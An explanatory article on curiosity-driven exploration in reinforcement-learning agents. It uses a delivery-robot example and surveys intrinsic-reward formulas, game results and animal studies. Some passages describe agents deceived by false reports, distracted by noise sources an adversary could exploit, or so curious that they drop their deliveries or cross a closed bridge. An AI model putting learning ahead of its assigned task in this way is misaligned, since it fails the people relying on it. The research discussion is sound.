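# Curiosity as a drive in artificial agents, and what it does when inputs are inadequate

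## Agents, models and inadequate inputs

Artificial curiosity is a field of machine learning concerned with programs and robots that choose some of their actions in order to learn from the outcomes. It developed largely within reinforcement learning, the study of how a machine can learn by trial and error from a numerical score. The machine is called an agent, which means anything that acts on its surroundings and gets something back. The agent takes an action, receives an observation (a camera image, a chess position, a line of text) and uses it to choose the next action. *Knowledge and surprise* (Nagel, 2023) describes reward as a special observation, a single number that serves as the agent's target, like the points in a game. Over many rounds, the agent shifts towards the actions that have led to more reward.

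Many agents also build a model from what they observe. A model is whatever the agent uses to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions. It may be a table of averages, a neural network or a list of hypotheses in plain English. The quality of its predictions is limited by the inputs used to build it.

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to a town across a river. It can take the bridge, which is usually quick, or the longer ring road. Before each trip it receives road reports from other drivers, and on the way it uses its own camera and clock. It earns more points the sooner the parcel arrives, and these points are its extrinsic reward, the score for the task. For each road, its model holds an expected travel time and a probability that the road is blocked. These estimates come from the reports and from the roads the robot has driven, so its evidence depends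 partly on its own past choices. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent that visits only a small part of its surroundings will have limited knowledge and make worse decisions as a result.

### Five ways an input can fall short

An input is inadequate when it does not let the agent tell apart the possibilities that matter to it. Whether an input is adequate therefore depends on the task. A report of travel times accurate to within ten minutes is good enough for choosing between two roads that differ by an hour, but close to useless if they differ by five minutes.

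The simplest case is missing input, as when nobody reports on the ring road and the robot has never driven it. To notice the gap, the robot needs a record of how much evidence supports each estimate, because "40 minutes" looks the same whether it came from two hundred trips or from a programmer's default. A count of past trips is enough, or a range instead of a single figure. Input can also be missing because the sensors detect only part of the situation. A chess program has access to the whole board, whereas animals, as Nagel notes, live in a partially observable world, though they can control which part they observe. A robot in that position also has to remember earlier inputs, because the current one isn't enough to determine the state of the world.

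Repeated measurements reveal noisy input. If the clock shows 18, 25 and 21 minutes for the same road under the same conditions, something the model does not capture is varying. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trips, so averaging a hundred trips cuts it to a tenth, but this does not make the next trip predictable. The robot may have the mean right to the second and still mispredict every morning because of the traffic lights. An agent that treats this remaining variation as learnable will keep studying it indefinitely.

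Out-of-date input is harder to catch, since every item in it was once correct. Two hundred bridge crossings last winter give a high count and a narrow range, which suggest there is nothing left to learn, but the council has since closed a lane. To catch such changes, the robot would have to date its evidence, lower its confidence in that evidence as it ages, and occasionally drive a road it already counts as known. Amin and colleagues cite Richard Sutton's 1990 demonstration that an agent in a maze that changes over time has to take some apparently inferior actions to learn efficiently, even if they reduce its short-run reward.

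Selected input can mislead even when every report is true and current. Suppose a bridge is closed one day in ten. Drivers, annoyed by closures, send a report on nine in ten of the days when it is closed but only one in ten of the days when it is open. Over a hundred days the robot receives nine reports of a closed bridge and nine of an open one, so a simple count suggests that the bridge is closed half the time. More reports from the same drivers would only make that wrong figure seem more certain. To detect the error, the robot has to model how reports come to reach it, treating the 82 days without a report as evidence too, or make its own observations on days chosen without regard to the reports. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) describes a related shift in machine learning. Older work assumed that the source answering an agent's queries was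 unbiased and consistent, but ratings and tags from real people turned out to be neither.

Someone may also write a false report to influence what the agent does. Suppose a rival courier firm tells the robot every morning that the bridge is closed. The reports are consistent, recent and numerous, so they pass all the checks above. To detect the deception, the robot would have to compare them with a source the rival doesn't control, such as its own camera at the riverbank, even though its model shows no sign of trouble. But a robot that believes the reports takes the ring road, so it never gets close enough to see that the bridge is open.

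Reinforcement learning also uses the word "deceptive" in a sense that doesn't involve anyone lying. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, describes deceptive rewards, where small improvements in reward lead the learner away from the best solution. In his example, a baby wants a box of sweets on top of a piece of furniture. Stretching out a hand brings the baby a little closer to the sweets but doesn't help with the plan that would work, which is to fetch a chair.

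### Exploring for the sake of reward

An agent can cut itself off from evidence even when no one is deceiving it. If the robot hit a traffic jam on its only crossing of the bridge, it will rate the bridge low, avoid it, and never make the trips that would correct the rating. The simplest standard remedy in reinforcement learning is the ε-greedy rule. As Nagel explains it, the agent picks a random action a small percentage of the time and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest.

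If that percentage is five, a robot choosing between two roads picks at random on one delivery in twenty. Half of those picks land on the road it has been avoiding, so it tries that road about once in forty trips. That is enough to correct a mistaken rating eventually. But the random picks don't depend on what the robot has already learned, so they send it down a familiar bad road as often as an untried one. The rule also works badly when a discovery takes several unusual steps in a row. Three such steps, each with a one in forty chance, occur together once in 64,000 attempts. Amin and colleagues add that random exploration can repeat unsafe actions, which matters much more for a robot than for a program that plays games.

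The other common remedy is optimism about actions that the agent has seldom tried. The agent adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward, and the bonus shrinks as the number of tries grows. This directs exploration to actions with little evidence, and the exploration stops by itself as evidence accumulates. Suppose the bridge has averaged 10 points over 100 trips and the ring road 8 points over 4, and the programmer sets the bonus at 6 divided by the square root of the number of trips. The bridge then scores 10.6 and the ring road 11, so the robot takes the ring road. If the ring road keeps averaging 8 points, two more trips lower its score below 10.6 and the robot returns to the bridge.

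Both remedies are forms of reward-driven exploration, in which the agent tries uncertain actions only because they may earn more extrinsic reward. This is easy to miss with optimism, because a bonus for the unfamiliar looks much like a reward for learning. Amin and colleagues group bonuses for rarely visited situations with bonuses for prediction error (the gap between what the model predicted and what the agent observed), and separate both from methods that ignore extrinsic reward. But the reason for the bonus matters, because if the bonus stands for the chance that the ring road earns more than it seems to, proof that the road can never earn more than 9 points removes that reason, however little else the robot knows about the road.

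### Acting in order to learn

A third option is for the robot to telephone the bridge keeper before setting out. The robot is certain that the call will take a minute and deliver no parcel, so optimism about the call's own payoff cannot give it a reason to call. Its only reason is what it will learn from the answer.

Choosing an action for what it is expected to teach has several names. Lopes and Montesano call it active learning, which they define broadly as any situation in which an agent looks for data instead of waiting to receive it. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes acting to learn from learning while acting, using the example of two agents that study a new material. The first generates a variety of hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and keeps a list of the failures. The second holds competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts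 for every experiment it could run, and runs the one whose result would best separate them. Both learn something, but only the second chooses its actions by what it expects to learn from them.

To pick the most informative experiment, the agent needs a measure of how much an answer would tell it. The usual one comes from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is about a question, in bits: it is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all the answers are equally likely. Expected information gain is the amount by which an observation should lower that entropy, averaged over everything the agent might observe:

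$$\text{EIG} = H(X) - \sum_{o} p(o)\,H(X \mid o), \qquad \text{where } H(X) = -\sum_{x} p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Here *X* is the question, *x* runs over its possible answers, *o* runs over the possible observations, each *p* is a probability according to the agent's own model, and *H*(*X* | *o*) is the entropy that remains after observation *o*. If the robot gives the bridge a 50 per cent chance of being open, the entropy of the question is 1 bit. A keeper who always answers correctly reduces it to zero, so calling the keeper has an expected gain of 1 bit. The expected gain falls to 0.53 bits if the keeper is right nine times in ten, because 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and to zero if the keeper answers by tossing a coin.

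The measure has two properties that cause trouble later. First, it ignores whether information is useful. At even odds, learning whether the bridge is open and learning whether its railings are green are each worth 1 bit, though only the first affects the delivery. Second, the agent computes the measure from its own model, including its model of the source. If the robot treats the rival's messages as always truthful, it will expect a full bit from each message that settles a question with even odds, and its uncertainty will fall to zero while its belief about the bridge becomes false.

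### Curious behaviour and a curiosity drive

Suppose the robot does call the keeper. This is curious behaviour because the robot chose the action expecting its outcome to improve the robot's model. The behaviour doesn't show why the robot seeks a better model. It may have calculated that a minute on the telephone saves, on average, more than a minute on the road. In that case, the knowledge is worth having only because it helps with the deliveries, a kind of worth that decision theorists call value of information. Or its designers may have built in a curiosity drive, a mechanism that treats improving the model as good in itself, whether or not it helps with anything else.

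Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, formalizes the drive by splitting the agent's reward into an external part, for goals such as not bumping into walls, and an intrinsic part, which the agent earns whenever its model improves. The two can be added together. A separate learning component then looks for actions that raise the total, and it treats reward for learning the same as reward for delivering parcels. How strong to make the drive is a separate decision. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) treats it as an exchange rate between knowledge and goals, which sets how much immediate progress on its task an agent will give up to learn more. At a rate of zero, the robot would make the call only if doing so helped it deliver parcels, while at a very high rate it would make calls all day instead of delivering.

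Writers use the word "curiosity" differently, which explains some of their apparent disagreements. Nagel reserves it for wanting knowledge for its own sake, so she considers AlphaZero, a game-playing program rewarded only for winning, completely incurious even though it gains knowledge. Amayuelas and colleagues also withhold the word from systems that choose their actions entirely by task reward. They propose testing whether an agent prefers the most informative of several actions with similar value for the task, and whether that preference disappears when the experimenter switches off the intrinsic signal. This test works well when there is a signal to switch off. When any such computation is buried inside a large network, they conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in the system, not that it has none.

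Another way to tell the two apart is to offer the agent knowledge that it cannot use. A robot with a strong enough drive will spend a minute finding out whether a bridge it will never cross again was open last Tuesday, while a robot that values knowledge only for its deliveries will not. Experiments on animals use similar logic. In a study that Nagel describes, octopuses touched clams more when they were hungry but explored plastic toys just as eagerly whether hungry or fed. This suggests that they were curious about the toys, though it rules out only hunger as the motive.

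The idea of a drive came from psychology, where Daniel Berlyne argued in 1960 that novelty, surprise and complexity create uncertainty that people act to reduce. Schmidhuber brought it into machine learning starting in 1990, at first with agents rewarded for their model's prediction errors, and from 1991 with agents rewarded for expected reductions in those errors.

Three views have developed since. The first is that designers should reward an agent for learning itself, because task reward is often too rare or too misleading to guide it. The second is that an agent that plans competently for any ordinary goal already has reason to seek the knowledge that goal requires, so a separate drive adds little except distraction. The third and most radical view makes knowledge the whole goal. Its main example is the knowledge-seeking agent, a theoretical agent whose only goal is to learn which environment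 it is in.

Views differ on four questions. The first is whether an agent that explores only for reward leaves errors in its model, as the robot does when it avoids the bridge after one bad morning. The second is whether curiosity protects against deception, since a curious agent may check a report but may also treat a liar's messages as a rich source of information. The third is whether language-model agents, which act in several steps through tools such as search or code, are curious at all. Amayuelas and colleagues hold that current ones only sample from a fixed distribution, and Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* that agents that came across a ready-made solution to their task ignored it in most runs. The fourth is whether curiosity makes an agent safer. A robot that checks its reports is harder to fool, but one with a strong enough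 drive might also cross a closed bridge to see what happens.

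## The case for rewarding an agent for learning

An agent that learns only from its task reward has nothing to learn from until it earns some. Supporters of a curiosity drive argue that also rewarding the agent for learning lets it keep learning when the task reward is absent or misleading, and gives it knowledge that it can use later. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, accepts that agents can pick up knowledge while they pursue food or points, but claims that curiosity speeds this up "by making it a direct goal for the agent, rather than a mere byproduct".

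### Rewards that come too rarely

The standard example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a labyrinth of 99 rooms and collects keys and other objects. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder to reach a key in the first room. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, estimate that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Nagel cites them but gives the figure as 500,000 attempts, which greatly overstates the difficulty because each attempt contains many steps.

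The figure matters less than how quickly it grows with the length of the sequence. Salimans and Chen show this with a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. At every position, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it over the edge and back to the start, and the only reward is at the far end. An agent that chooses at random needs on the order of 2<sup>N</sup> steps to get past N positions, about a thousand for ten positions and a million for twenty. Until it first reaches the reward, every action has earned zero, so the agent has no reason to rate a correct step above a step over the edge.

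A reward for learning can break a long sequence into short ones. A random agent completes the three unusual steps together only once in 64,000 attempts. If each new step also earns a reward, the agent can master them one at a time, in about 40 attempts each. The total is then about 120 attempts, plus the practice it needs to repeat each step reliably.

The game results are consistent with this. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, trained on game score alone and had not scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge after a million rounds, according to Nagel, while an average human scores about 4,700. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes an agent that also earned a reward for prediction errors. The agent beat the human average and sometimes found all 24 rooms of the first level.

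But curiosity is not the only remedy. Salimans and Chen reached 74,500 points without rewarding the agent for learning. They recorded one human playthrough, started the agent near its end, and moved the starting point back whenever at least a fifth of the program's parallel copies matched the human's score from there. Uber reported more than 35,000 points for Go-Explore, a program that does search for new game states. Irpan (2018) objected that its search relied heavily on a game that either responds identically every time or lets the program restart from any state. Salimans and Chen's method needs such restarts too. The argument from rare rewards is therefore strongest for agents, such as delivery robots, that act in a world that can't be reset to an earlier state, and for tasks that no one has demonstrated to them.

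### Rewards that lead the wrong way

A frequent reward can be worse than a rare one if it encourages the wrong behaviour, as it does for the baby reaching for the sweets. Oudeyer thinks the baby should "simply forget about this target sweet box for a while" and go back to playing. Some months later it will be able to walk, push chairs and climb on them, and it will then have a few obvious ways to get the sweets.

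He also explains why the baby cannot plan its way to the chair. The baby still sees a chair as an obstacle and cannot consider using one as a step, so it cannot estimate how likely the plan is to work or what it would gain by finding out. This is a serious problem for the view that an agent's goals already give it enough reason to explore, because an agent can only calculate the value of answering questions it can pose.

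Forestier and colleagues (2017) put a robot in a similar position in an experiment that Oudeyer describes. The robot sits among objects that include a joystick, a toy crane that the joystick controls, and a ball that only the crane can reach. An engineer wants the ball to move forward as fast as possible. If the robot were rewarded only for the ball's speed, nearly every random arm movement would earn zero reward, since most don't even touch the joystick.

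Forestier and colleagues had the robot set its own goals instead, such as moving its hand to the right or pushing the joystick along a certain path. It spent most of its time on the goals at which it was improving fastest and ignored the ball's speed. It practised with its hand first, because it improved most there, and knocked the joystick while doing so. The joystick then became the most promising thing to practise, which led to the crane and then to the ball, all within a few hours. Accidents helped because the robot recorded every outcome. If it tried to move its hand right but moved it left and hit the joystick, it still learned something about the joystick.

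The ball is a rare reward, though, not a misleading one. For misleading rewards, Oudeyer cites Lehman and Stanley's 2008 work on novelty search, which selects behaviours for being different from earlier ones. It sometimes solved hard problems while ignoring the task's score completely. He also credits much of the robot's success to its surroundings, where the things it could easily learn to control happened to lead to the ball. If the same robot were placed among fifty toys unconnected to the ball, it may well master all of them before it gets to the ball.

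### Learning before there is a task

Suppose the delivery robot spends a quiet afternoon driving down side streets. It delivers nothing, but if the bridge closes next month or the firm takes on customers in another district, it will already have travel times for those streets. Nagel describes this as the difference between a route and a map. A route is a series of turns that leads to one goal, and a single obstacle can make it useless. A map works from any starting point and for journeys its maker never had in mind. If a driver with a mental map hears on the radio that her exit is closed, she can work out another before she gets there, even one she has never used.

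Animals have a further reason to be curious. Gianluca Baldassarre, quoted by Nagel, argues that animals learn poorly when the result of an action comes long after it, so hunger alone could never teach them a long chain of actions. Curiosity lets them learn the actions separately, before they need to combine them.

Schmidhuber's reward for improving the model directs the agent towards things it can learn to predict. The agent gets no reward for watching random static, which is unpredictable, and soon gets none in a dark room, where there is little to learn. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, adopts the same reward as the single core objective of human and artificial agents. On this view, the agent moves on to harder problems as its abilities grow, without anyone choosing them. But Csaky also conjectures that an agent might be pushed towards better prediction even without a reward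 for learning, because acting, remembering and relearning use resources. If so, an explicit drive to learn may be unnecessary in some realistic settings.

The most direct test is to remove the task reward and see what the agent learns. Nagel reports that agents trained on curiosity alone, without the game score, do surprisingly well at many video games. She suspects this is largely because designers build games to appeal to human curiosity. A player who keeps looking for new scenes will usually collect points along the way, but bookkeeping software doesn't reward exploration like this.

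A Mario-playing agent built by Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues earned intrinsic reward for outcomes it failed to predict. According to Quanta Magazine, nothing penalized it for dying, but it learned to avoid death because dying kept it from seeing anything new. Halfway through the first level, it came to a gap that takes 15 or 16 precisely ordered actions to cross. It fell in every time, and once it could predict the fall perfectly, its intrinsic reward ran out, as a task reward also can at an obstacle. Agrawal blames the failure partly on the controls, which the program could press only at fixed intervals.

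### Rats, pens and electric shocks

Renner (1988), in *Learning During Exploration*, tested whether the way a rat explores affects what it can do in an emergency. He housed eight rats in large shared cages with tunnels, wooden toys and assorted junk, about half of which he replaced every day. Eight others lived alone in small bare cages. After thirty days, each rat spent ten minutes on each of two nights in an arena with an escape hole in the floor. A box covered the hole, and its only opening was in the top. On the third night, a noisy radio-controlled car chased the rats one at a time for up to three minutes. All eight rats from the furnished cages escaped, each faster than any rat from the bare cages. Six of the rats from the bare cages never escaped.

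On the first night the two groups had moved around the arena about equally, but the rats from the furnished cages had spent more time investigating the box. Across all the rats, those that had leaned on it, climbed it or gone inside escaped much sooner (the correlation with escape time was −0.80). In older maze experiments almost any movement would have shown a rat the layout, but Renner points out that wandering at random would not have revealed the exit here.

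He then chased twelve new rats that had never visited the arena. None of those from bare cages escaped, and those from furnished cages were again faster. Nagel credits their earlier experience of exploring objects. That is plausible, but the furnished cages also provided company and space, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the toys. Renner also chose which rat went into which cage, so the groups differed in their opportunities to explore, not in how curious they were at the outset.

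The rats learned something useful, but the experiment does not show that they wanted to learn it for its own sake. Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, tested for that motive by offering people knowledge that was useless and sometimes painful to obtain. In one study, participants who believed they were waiting for another experiment to start could pass the time by clicking thirty pens. A red sticker on ten of the pens meant a mild electric shock, and a green sticker on another ten meant no shock. The ten with yellow stickers included pens of both kinds.

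Nagel reports that people clicked an average of 4.2 yellow pens, 1.7 green and 1.0 red in four minutes. The counts varied a great deal between people, with a standard deviation of 3.7 for the yellow pens. Boredom may explain why people clicked pens at all, but it does not easily explain why they preferred yellow, because anyone who wanted variety could have alternated between red and green.

The other studies are evidence against the idea that people had considered the answers and decided they were worth the discomfort. In one, participants could click 48 buttons on a screen, each of which played either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* reports that people clicked about 39 buttons when most were unlabelled and about 28 when most were labelled, and that those who clicked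 more felt worse afterwards. In an online study with hidden pictures of insects, people who first had to predict how they would feel uncovered fewer of them. Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* notes that Hsee and Ruan tested only unpleasant or neutral outcomes, and that curiosity often leads to good ones.

Monkeys also value information they can't use. In an experiment by Wang and Hayden that Nagel cites, rhesus monkeys gave up some of their juice to learn the outcomes of gambles they could no longer affect. They gave up the most when the odds were close to even, which is when learning the outcome provides the most information.

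These findings give only limited support for building curiosity into machines. Renner's experiments with rats show that exploring without a task can be useful later, and Hsee and Ruan's experiments show that people can want to know something even when knowing it brings no benefit. Neither compares a creature that has a curiosity drive with an equally capable one that plans well but lacks the drive, which is the comparison an engineer needs. Some simulations come closer to it. Oudeyer cites models in which evolution, selecting only for reproductive success in changing environments, produced agents with intrinsic rewards.

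Even so, curiosity evolved in animals that have short lives and no instructions, while an engineer can often give an agent demonstrations, simulated practice or a better-designed score. Trevor Darrell, one of the researchers behind the Mario agent, told Quanta Magazine that a cargo robot following a yellow line on the floor needs no curiosity, because its designers can tell it everything in advance. Curiosity would be more useful to a search-and-rescue robot in a collapsed building, whose designers can't do that.

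### Curiosity and truth

Nagel argues that curiosity aims at knowledge. She relies on what philosophers call the factivity of knowledge, which means that only truths can be known. A belief that turns out to be false was therefore never knowledge, however confident the person felt.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives a different account, at least in some passages that Nagel quotes. He writes that curiosity is satisfied by acquiring a belief that answers the question. Nagel objects that a false belief can also answer the question. If any answer were enough, curiosity would make animals decisive but not accurate, and it would be hard to see why evolution favoured it. The same objection applies to a robot rewarded only for reducing its own uncertainty, since the rival firm's false reports would earn it as much reward as true ones.

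An octopus presumably has no concept of knowledge, so Nagel has to explain how it could seek knowledge. She compares curiosity with thirst. Thirst exists to keep the whole body hydrated, but the cells in the forebrain that make an animal want to drink detect only the concentration of ions, which is a stand-in for hydration. Surprise is the stand-in for curiosity. An animal that enjoys surprise seeks situations that its model of the world predicts badly. Each surprise corrects the model, so the animal has to look elsewhere for the next one. Nagel calls this interaction adversarial because one process seeks out errors and another removes them.

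This explains how surprise could lead to truth, but it depends on the agent continuing to encounter evidence that corrects its beliefs. Nagel concedes that an illusion can be surprising and leave a false belief behind. A false belief can also persist because it produces no surprises, as with the robot that believes the bridge is closed and never goes near it. Nagel's thesis is best read as a claim about what curiosity is for. It does not guarantee that any particular reward for surprise will produce a true model.

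### Why AlphaZero can do without

AlphaZero looks like a counterexample to the case for rewarding learning. It earns +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and nothing for learning, yet it plays chess better than any human. Nagel argues that it knows which move is best in many positions. An opening that won once by luck soon loses against slightly different play, so after millions of games, the moves that AlphaZero still ranks highest are ranked there mostly because they lead to wins.

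Her explanation is that chess is an unusually helpful environment. The whole board is visible, and a game averages only about 40 moves a side, so feedback comes soon. In the natural world, food and mates are rare among many other signals, and an animal that sees only part of its surroundings does poorly if it spends its time on what it already knows.

Visibility and frequent reward are separate advantages, however, and frequent reward may matter more. A chess player also gets no reward until the end of the game, but AlphaZero plays against itself. When both sides are beginners, one of them will still win some of the time, so even clumsy play earns a reward to learn from. The skull in Montezuma's Revenge does not become easier to match a beginner's skill. So an agent that could see its whole world might still need curiosity if success required a long sequence of actions that it was unlikely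 to find by chance.

### How much curiosity to add

In the standard design, a number called β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward in the total:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{extrinsic}} + \beta \, r_{\text{intrinsic}}.$$

Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points for a delivery by its usual road. An unfamiliar street is slower and earns 8, but the first trip along it improves the robot's model by 5 units, and each later trip improves it by half as much as the one before. The robot picks the trip with the higher total. If β is 0.1, the new street scores 8.5 and the robot never tries it. If β is 1, the street scores 13 and then 10.5, so the robot takes it twice. The score then drops to 9.25, and the robot returns to its usual road.

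With β at 10, the robot takes the street five times, which does little harm. The harm comes from places where it can learn but not deliver. A dead end that would teach it as much as the street now scores 50, 25 and 12.5 on the first three visits, all more than a delivery. In a town with a thousand dead ends, the robot could make 3,000 trips without a parcel before it went back to making deliveries on every trip.

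How large β needs to be depends on the problem. Before the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, every action earns zero points, so in principle even a tiny β is enough to rank actions by what the agent learns from them. But Oudeyer's baby already gets some reward for stretching out a hand, so β must be large enough for the reward for playing with chairs to outweigh it. His advice to forget the sweets for a while amounts to dropping the extrinsic term.

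Whether β should shrink over time depends partly on whether the intrinsic reward fades by itself. In the example it does, because the robot learns less from each successive trip. But if the designer rewarded prediction error instead, the traffic lights on the slower street might keep that error at 3 units however often the robot drove there. With β at 1, the street would then score 11 every time, so the robot would always take it and lose 2 points on every delivery. Nagel describes agents that get stuck in the same way on coin flips, or on a television whose channel changes at random whenever they act.

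Lowering β below two-thirds would free the robot from the traffic lights. A designer might lower it to zero once the robot seems to know the town, but that would remove the robot's extra reason to check whether the town has changed. If the council later widens the slower street, the robot may never find out. Rein Houthooft, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that he would want any AI to have intrinsic motivation and that tuning it is the hard part. In the traffic-light case, though, a designer who rewarded improvement instead of error would have had much less to tune.

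## How a reward for learning is computed, and what noise does to it

Prediction error and improvement are both measures of learning, which the agent has to compute from what it has stored. Most of the measures in use give a high reward for new places. They differ mainly in how they reward events that are partly random.

Suppose the delivery robot has an idle hour at the depot and can watch one of three things. The first is a clerk repeatedly tossing a coin that the robot knows is fair. The second is a coin of unknown bias, and the robot starts out treating every chance of heads from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The third is a blank screen. The robot can learn only from watching the second coin.

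### Counting visits

The simplest reward depends on *N*(*s*), the number of times the agent has been in situation *s*, including the current visit:

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}.$$

The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The agent needs to store only one number per situation.

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, use a version based on the share of visits that a situation has received:

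$$r = -\log p(s), \qquad p(s) = \frac{C(s) + 1/K}{T + 1},$$

where *C*(*s*) is the number of earlier visits to *s*, *K* is the number of situations and *T* is the total number of visits so far. In a town with 100 junctions, after 99 visits, a junction the robot has never seen earns 13.3 bits and one it has seen nine times earns 3.5. This reward never runs out. Even when the robot has visited every junction equally often, each is still worth about 6.6 bits, and the robot does best by continuing to spread its visits evenly. That wastes time in a town that never changes, but in a town that does change it means that no street goes unchecked for long.

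A count measures familiarity, which is only loosely related to learning. Under the first formula, the coins and the blank screen all earn 1 at the first look and 0.3 at the eleventh.

Counting also fails when situations rarely repeat. A screen of ten by ten black or white dots can show 2<sup>100</sup> patterns of static, so an agent that counts patterns would treat almost every one as new. A count also records only how often a stimulus has appeared. According to Sun, Qian and Miao (2022), in *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity*, the psychologist Berlyne held that novelty also depends on how recently a person has met the stimulus and how similar it is to others they have met.

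Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds similarity:

$$r = \lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2.$$

Here *f* is a neural network with fixed random weights, and the agent trains a second network, *f̂*, to reproduce its output in the situations the agent visits. The second network's error is low in situations similar to those and high in unfamiliar ones, so it reflects how often the agent has visited similar situations. OpenAI's agent that beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge used this error as a reward. But a coin has only two faces, so once *f̂* has matched *f* on both, the reward is close to zero, although the robot may have barely begun to learn the second coin's bias.

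### Rewarding prediction error

To reward what an agent learns about the consequences of its actions, the designer can use the error of its model. There are two common forms:

$$r = \lVert o_{t+1} - \hat o_{t+1} \rVert^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = -\log_2 p(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The first is the squared distance between the observation and the prediction, and it suits camera images. The second, called surprise, suits a model that gives a probability for each outcome. It is zero for an outcome the model gave a probability of 1, and it grows as the outcome becomes less likely. Either way, the agent only has to store its current model.

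The coin the robot knows is fair gives 1 bit of surprise on every flip. The unknown coin also gives 1 bit on the first flip, because the robot has no reason to favour either side. The blank screen gives no surprise. If the unknown coin lands heads nine times in ten, its average surprise falls towards 0.47 bits as the robot learns this. The robot then prefers the fair coin, even though it never had anything to learn about that coin.

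This is called the noisy-TV problem, after work by Burda and colleagues in 2018 in which agents rewarded for prediction error kept changing the channel on a television instead of exploring. Schmidhuber had already recognized the difficulty in 1991. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish noise that is present whatever the agent does, such as a television already showing static, from noise the agent triggers, as with a remote control. The second kind is harder to filter out and would also be useful to anyone who wanted to distract the agent.

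Surprise is nevertheless a good guide for a while. Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents in worlds of 100 locations, made up of corridors and rooms. In one room, every action moved the agent to a random neighbouring location. Agents rewarded for surprise were among the best at finding every location and at building an accurate model. They settled in the random room only after they had learned their surroundings. Gruaz and colleagues also found that surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87 while an agent wandered at random through a world it was still learning. Almost everything is both surprising and informative to an agent that has just started learning, so it may be hard to tell from a short trial which reward a designer has built in.

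### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

Pathak and colleagues, who built the Mario-playing agent, tried to remove irrelevant noise before computing the error:

$$r = \lVert \phi(o_{t+1}) - \hat\phi(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

where φ is a network that reduces each observation to a short list of features, and φ̂ is the agent's prediction of those features from the current situation and action. To obtain φ, they trained a network to work out from two successive observations which action the agent had taken between them. Features that help with this tend to describe things the agent's actions change, such as its own position. Leaves blowing in the background are no help, so φ can leave them out.

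The filter works on a television that always shows static, but it can fail if the agent has a remote control that changes the picture. A change in the picture is then evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training can lead φ to encode the picture.

It may also discard things worth learning. The robot's actions don't affect whether the bridge is open, so a robot with these features might get no reward for learning to predict closures. The same is true of the unknown coin, which a clerk tosses whether or not the robot is watching.

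### Separating ignorance from chance

The robot's uncertainty about a flip has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the coin's bias, and more flips reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the coin itself and would remain even if the robot knew the bias. For the first flip of the unknown coin, the expected surprise is 1 bit. If the robot knew the bias, the expected surprise would be 0.72 bits, averaged over the biases it considers possible. The difference, 0.28 bits, is due to ignorance. After five heads and five tails, the robot still expects heads half the time, so the expected surprise of the next flip is still 1 bit, but now 0.94 bits are due to chance and only 0.06 to ignorance.

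One way to estimate the second part is to subtract the first. Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2022) had the agent predict both the next observation and how far it was likely to be from that prediction:

$$r = \lVert o_{t+1} - \hat o_{t+1} \rVert^2 - \lambda\,\hat\sigma^2(s_t, a_t),$$

where σ̂² is the predicted size of the noise and λ sets how much of it to subtract. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. A robot that has learned to expect an error of 0.25 therefore earns nothing when λ is 1. Until it has learned this, the noise still earns a reward.

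Another approach is to train several models and reward the agent where their predictions disagree:

$$r = \text{Var}_i\,[f_i(s_t, a_t)].$$

The models start from different random weights or are trained on different samples of the data. Their predictions differ when there is little data and converge on the same average as data accumulates. All of them predict 0.5 for the fair coin, so it produces no reward however long the clerk tosses it. For the unknown coin, if the models represented the robot's full range of beliefs, the variance of their predictions would be 0.083 before the first flip and 0.019 after ten.

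Disagreement takes more computation and memory because the agent has to train and store every model. The models also take longer to learn the average of static on a screen than that of a coin toss, so they can go on disagreeing about the static for some time. And models trained on the same selective road reports can agree on a wrong figure for the bridge, and then the robot gets no reward for checking it.

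Information gain measures the change in the agent's beliefs directly. For one actual observation *o*, the reward is

$$r = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid D, o)\,\big\|\,p(\theta \mid D)\big),$$

where θ is the unknown quantity (here the coin's bias), *D* is the earlier data, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the new beliefs are from the old ones. Seeing heads rules out a coin that always lands tails and makes biases towards heads more likely, a change worth 0.28 bits. After fifty heads and fifty tails, another flip has an expected gain of less than 0.01 bits. The fair coin and the blank screen always earn zero, because the robot's beliefs about them never change.

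The robot can store its beliefs about a coin as two counts, but for a model that predicts camera images, it would need a probability for every possible setting of a large neural network's weights. Researchers use approximations instead, such as Bayesian neural networks, which keep a range of values for each weight. Hou and colleagues describe these methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale to images.

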